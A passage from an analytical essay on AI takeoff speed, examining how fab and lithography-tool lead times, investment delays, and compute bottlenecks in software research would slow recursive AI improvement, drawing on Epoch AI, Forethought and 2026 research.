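The delay reaches nearly five years because Epoch AI assumes that investors want to see the returns on one expansion before they pay for the next, so the extra lead times add up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 tenfold increases, which lengthens the lead time by 1.8 years by the end of the growth. It also takes 5.3 expansions of 2.2-fold each. If each expansion takes 0.9 years longer on average, the total delay is about 4.8 years. This arithmetic reproduces Epoch AI's date, though its researchers may have calculated it differently.

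The forecast is sensitive to how quickly lead times grow. Epoch AI thinks they could plausibly grow by only four months per tenfold increase, which would cut the total delay to about a year and a half. It also points out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and that companies can apply for permits before they have the money to build.

Investment since then has stayed close to the old trend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total computing power of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI's more recent estimate is 2.6-fold. If FLOP/$ doubles every 2.5 years, these figures imply that investment in chips grows 2- to 2.5-fold a year, a range that includes OpenAI's 2.2-fold.

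But it is too early to call the forecast wrong. By the arithmetic above, longer lead times would have reduced first-year growth only from 2.2-fold to about 2-fold, a change too small to detect in these figures. Waits for fab tools have also lengthened since the essay appeared, as Epoch AI's argument would suggest.

Takeoff itself would weaken the effect. Investors who were sure that AI would pay off could order the whole expansion at once instead of waiting for results. They would still have to wait for fabs and tools, but those waits would no longer accumulate, so they would lose about 1.8 years instead of five.

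### Three feedback loops

Once AI does the work of improving AI, each improvement makes the next one easier. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides this process into three feedback loops. The table gives the paper's rough estimates of how likely each loop is to accelerate on its own and how far it could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main wait | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth |
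|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and other software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Chip designs, processes and tools | Months to adapt fabs, many months to make a stock of chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with the help of robots | Years to build fabs | 80% | 10^5 using energy on Earth |

A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. The slowest loop has the best odds of accelerating because twice as many robots can build about twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots raises the output above double. In software, researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder to find. The odds don't include the chance that regulation or conflict stops any of the loops.

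The estimated delays for chip technology are too short for some kinds of improvement. Forethought notes in an appendix that a fab can often start printing a new Nvidia design without delay, but an improved EUV scanner has to be built and installed first. Forethought has since agreed that improvements at ASML take longer than the months it estimated.

They argue that a loop doesn't have to move at the pace of its slowest part, because AI will speed up the quick parts first and the slow parts often contribute little, as they say basic materials science does in chip technology. But they count ASML's research among the larger sources of progress, so this argument doesn't apply to the wait for new scanners. Their other argument, that more advanced AI would find ways to shorten the waits, still applies.

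Forethought describes three plausible ways for the loops to combine, and a shortage of tool factories would have a different effect in each:

- In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology can't accelerate without more factories. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024, and slow construction holds it back from the beginning.
- In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows. Progress stays relatively slow until better and more plentiful chips arrive, so a wait for tools makes the slow period longer.
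- In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI then finds faster ways to make chips, so today's construction times no longer apply.

### How much a delay slows the production loop

A simple equation shows what waiting does to a loop in which compute helps to build more compute. Suppose each unit of compute in use leads to the production of *a* new units a year, which arrive after a delay of τ years (the Greek letter tau). Today's deliveries then depend on how much compute existed τ years ago. If compute grows exponentially at a rate r, the stock at that time was smaller by a factor of e^(−rτ), so:

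r = a × e^(−rτ)

The table gives the results for an illustrative value of *a* = 1 a year.

| Delay | Growth rate r | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 1.2 years | 4.1 years |
| 3 years | 0.35 | 2.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 4 years | 0.30 | 2.3 years | 7.7 years |
| 4.75 years | 0.27 | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| 5 years | 0.27 | 2.6 years | 8.7 years |

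With a three-year delay, for example, the stock three years ago was 35% the size of today's, so it produces new compute equal to 35% of today's stock each year. This matches the growth rate.

A longer delay slows growth without stopping it. If a new fab takes four years to reach full output and tool factories add nine months, the doubling time rises from 2.3 to 2.5 years. Every tenfold increase then takes about nine months longer.

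The delay also limits how much AI labour can help. If AI made each unit of compute ten times as productive (*a* = 10), the doubling time with a four-year delay would fall only from 2.3 years to one. At the same productivity but without a delay, it would be 25 days. An AI system used to speed up growth would therefore have good reason to work on building fabs faster instead of just ordering more of them.

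The equation describes steady growth after the loop has been running for a while. At the start, the loop has no effect until the first orders are delivered. If that takes four years, a three-year takeoff would end before the loop completed one round. Only fabs and tool factories that companies had already started building could add chips in time.

### Can software improve without more chips?

A delay in chip production can slow software progress only if researchers need more chips for their experiments. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion say researchers do need them. Researchers can make these experiments more efficient, but good ideas also get harder to find. With a fixed stock of chips, the sceptics argue, progress would eventually slow no matter how many AI researchers were working.

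Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a mathematical version of this argument, taken from economics:

pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Compute, labour and the pace are measured relative to today, so all three start at 1. The parameter ρ measures how well labour can substitute for compute. When ρ is negative, the labour term approaches zero as labour grows without limit, so with compute still at 1 the pace can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2, this limit is 2^5 = 32 times today's pace. The table shows the pace on a fixed stock of chips.

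| AI research labour, compared with today | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 320 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 | 5.7 |

Epoch AI researchers have cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4. If AI research worked the same way, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make it only about six times as fast.

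The essay argues that AI research is more flexible than manufacturing and that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. The manufacturing studies measured what happens when a company has more workers, but AI researchers could also get smarter and think faster. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one, and their median answer was six times as fast. Better algorithms also let experiments use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them.

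The author also argues from history. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers can run fewer experiments close to that size than they could ten years ago. Algorithmic progress hasn't slowed as a result, which is good evidence that researchers can learn from relatively small experiments. But the total compute available for research grew enormously over the same period, so we can't infer much about what researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips.

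Forethought concludes that limits on compute are unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. The table partly supports that view, since ρ makes little difference when there is ten times as much labour. But with 1,000 times as much, progress at ρ = −0.2 is already only a third as fast as at ρ = 0. Forethought's overall estimate is a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. A fab or tool factory started during such an explosion would not open until after it had ended.

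If compute does limit research, a hardware delay lowers the maximum pace of progress, which in the formula is proportional to compute. Suppose a shortage of fabs and tools cut the growth of research compute from 2.6-fold to 1.6-fold a year. After three years, researchers would have less than a quarter of the compute they would otherwise have had, and the maximum pace would be lower by the same factor. The actual loss would be smaller if AI labour were still too scarce to bring progress close to the maximum.

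### What the evidence from 2026 shows

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as chips and human researchers. In their model, it could if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- The return to research is about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year.
- The effect of better algorithms on AI capability is about 6.5. Multiplying their efficiency by e (about 2.7) raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 6.5 points.
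- The effect of AI capability on research is the increase in research productivity from each extra point on the index.

The last number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. The paper's estimate, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, is about 9% since the first coding agents appeared.

At 9%, the product is about 0.59. An improvement in software leads to another 59% as large, then one 34% as large as the first, and so on. Including the first, these improvements add up to about 2.4 times the original, so the loop magnifies progress from other sources but fades without them. If the strength of the loop stayed the same and the growth in chips and staff halved, software progress would eventually halve too. A long hardware delay would then slow takeoff by more than the simple calculation from Davidson's model suggests.

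This estimate is very rough, and small changes to the inputs could reverse the conclusion. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, not threefold. If that is right and the other numbers hold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and software progress could already sustain its own acceleration. But research effort may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

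The paper suggests that the 9% has been rising, so the loop may become self-sustaining soon. Forethought's more optimistic figures describe a later stage, when AI does all the research. Forethought cites an estimate that, at that stage, doubling the cognitive work put into software research would produce 1.2 doublings of software quality, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Progress accelerates if the figure is above 1. This estimate is compatible with a weaker loop today, while people still do much of the work.

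There is little direct evidence on whether labour can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that a study by Whitfill and Wu, which tried to measure this from changes in the prices of labour and compute, was inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Sceptics can take this as a sign that research needs a lot of compute, but it also means that a company has a large pool of compute to use more efficiently before it needs more chips.

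Software progress could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Further progress would depend on human researchers improving the other process or on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely. A takeoff made up of growth spurts would resemble Forethought's bumpy scenario, in which the time needed to build fabs and their tools matters a lot.

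### Slow progress leaves time to build fabs

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has pointed out that construction times matter less if very powerful AI is still far off. If AI capable of taking over the world arrives around 2040 after fairly steady progress, chipmakers will have had time to expand their fabs.

ASML's plans are consistent with this. They imply that the number of EUV scanners in use will grow by about 23% a year through 2028. If that rate continued, the number would reach ten times its 2025 level around the end of 2036. This would require several new tool factories, but the industry could build them one after another without an emergency programme.

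Greenblatt also considers a less steady path, in which AI's economic value grows slowly for years before progress picks up again around 2040. AI might still earn enough in the meantime to pay for a tenfold expansion of fabs. He thinks AI would have to create well over $1 trillion of economic value a year to fund that expansion, and he doubts it will do so long before it is capable of taking over.

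But investors may not wait for AI to create that much value. At Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, the 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity that the United States is adding in 2026 would cost about $1 trillion. Some of it isn't for AI, and only part of the money reaches chipmakers and tool makers, but spending on this scale shows that companies will pay for a large expansion because they expect future earnings. They may stop paying if progress slows, much as ASML's customers ordered fewer scanners after 2022 than it had prepared to build.

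If AI takes over most research within the next two or three years, the semiconductor industry won't have time to expand much first. Takeoff would then depend mainly on chips already in use and fabs already under construction. A shortage of tool factories would matter most if takeoff begins before the industry has expanded but lasts longer than the four or five years needed to bring new fabs to full output.
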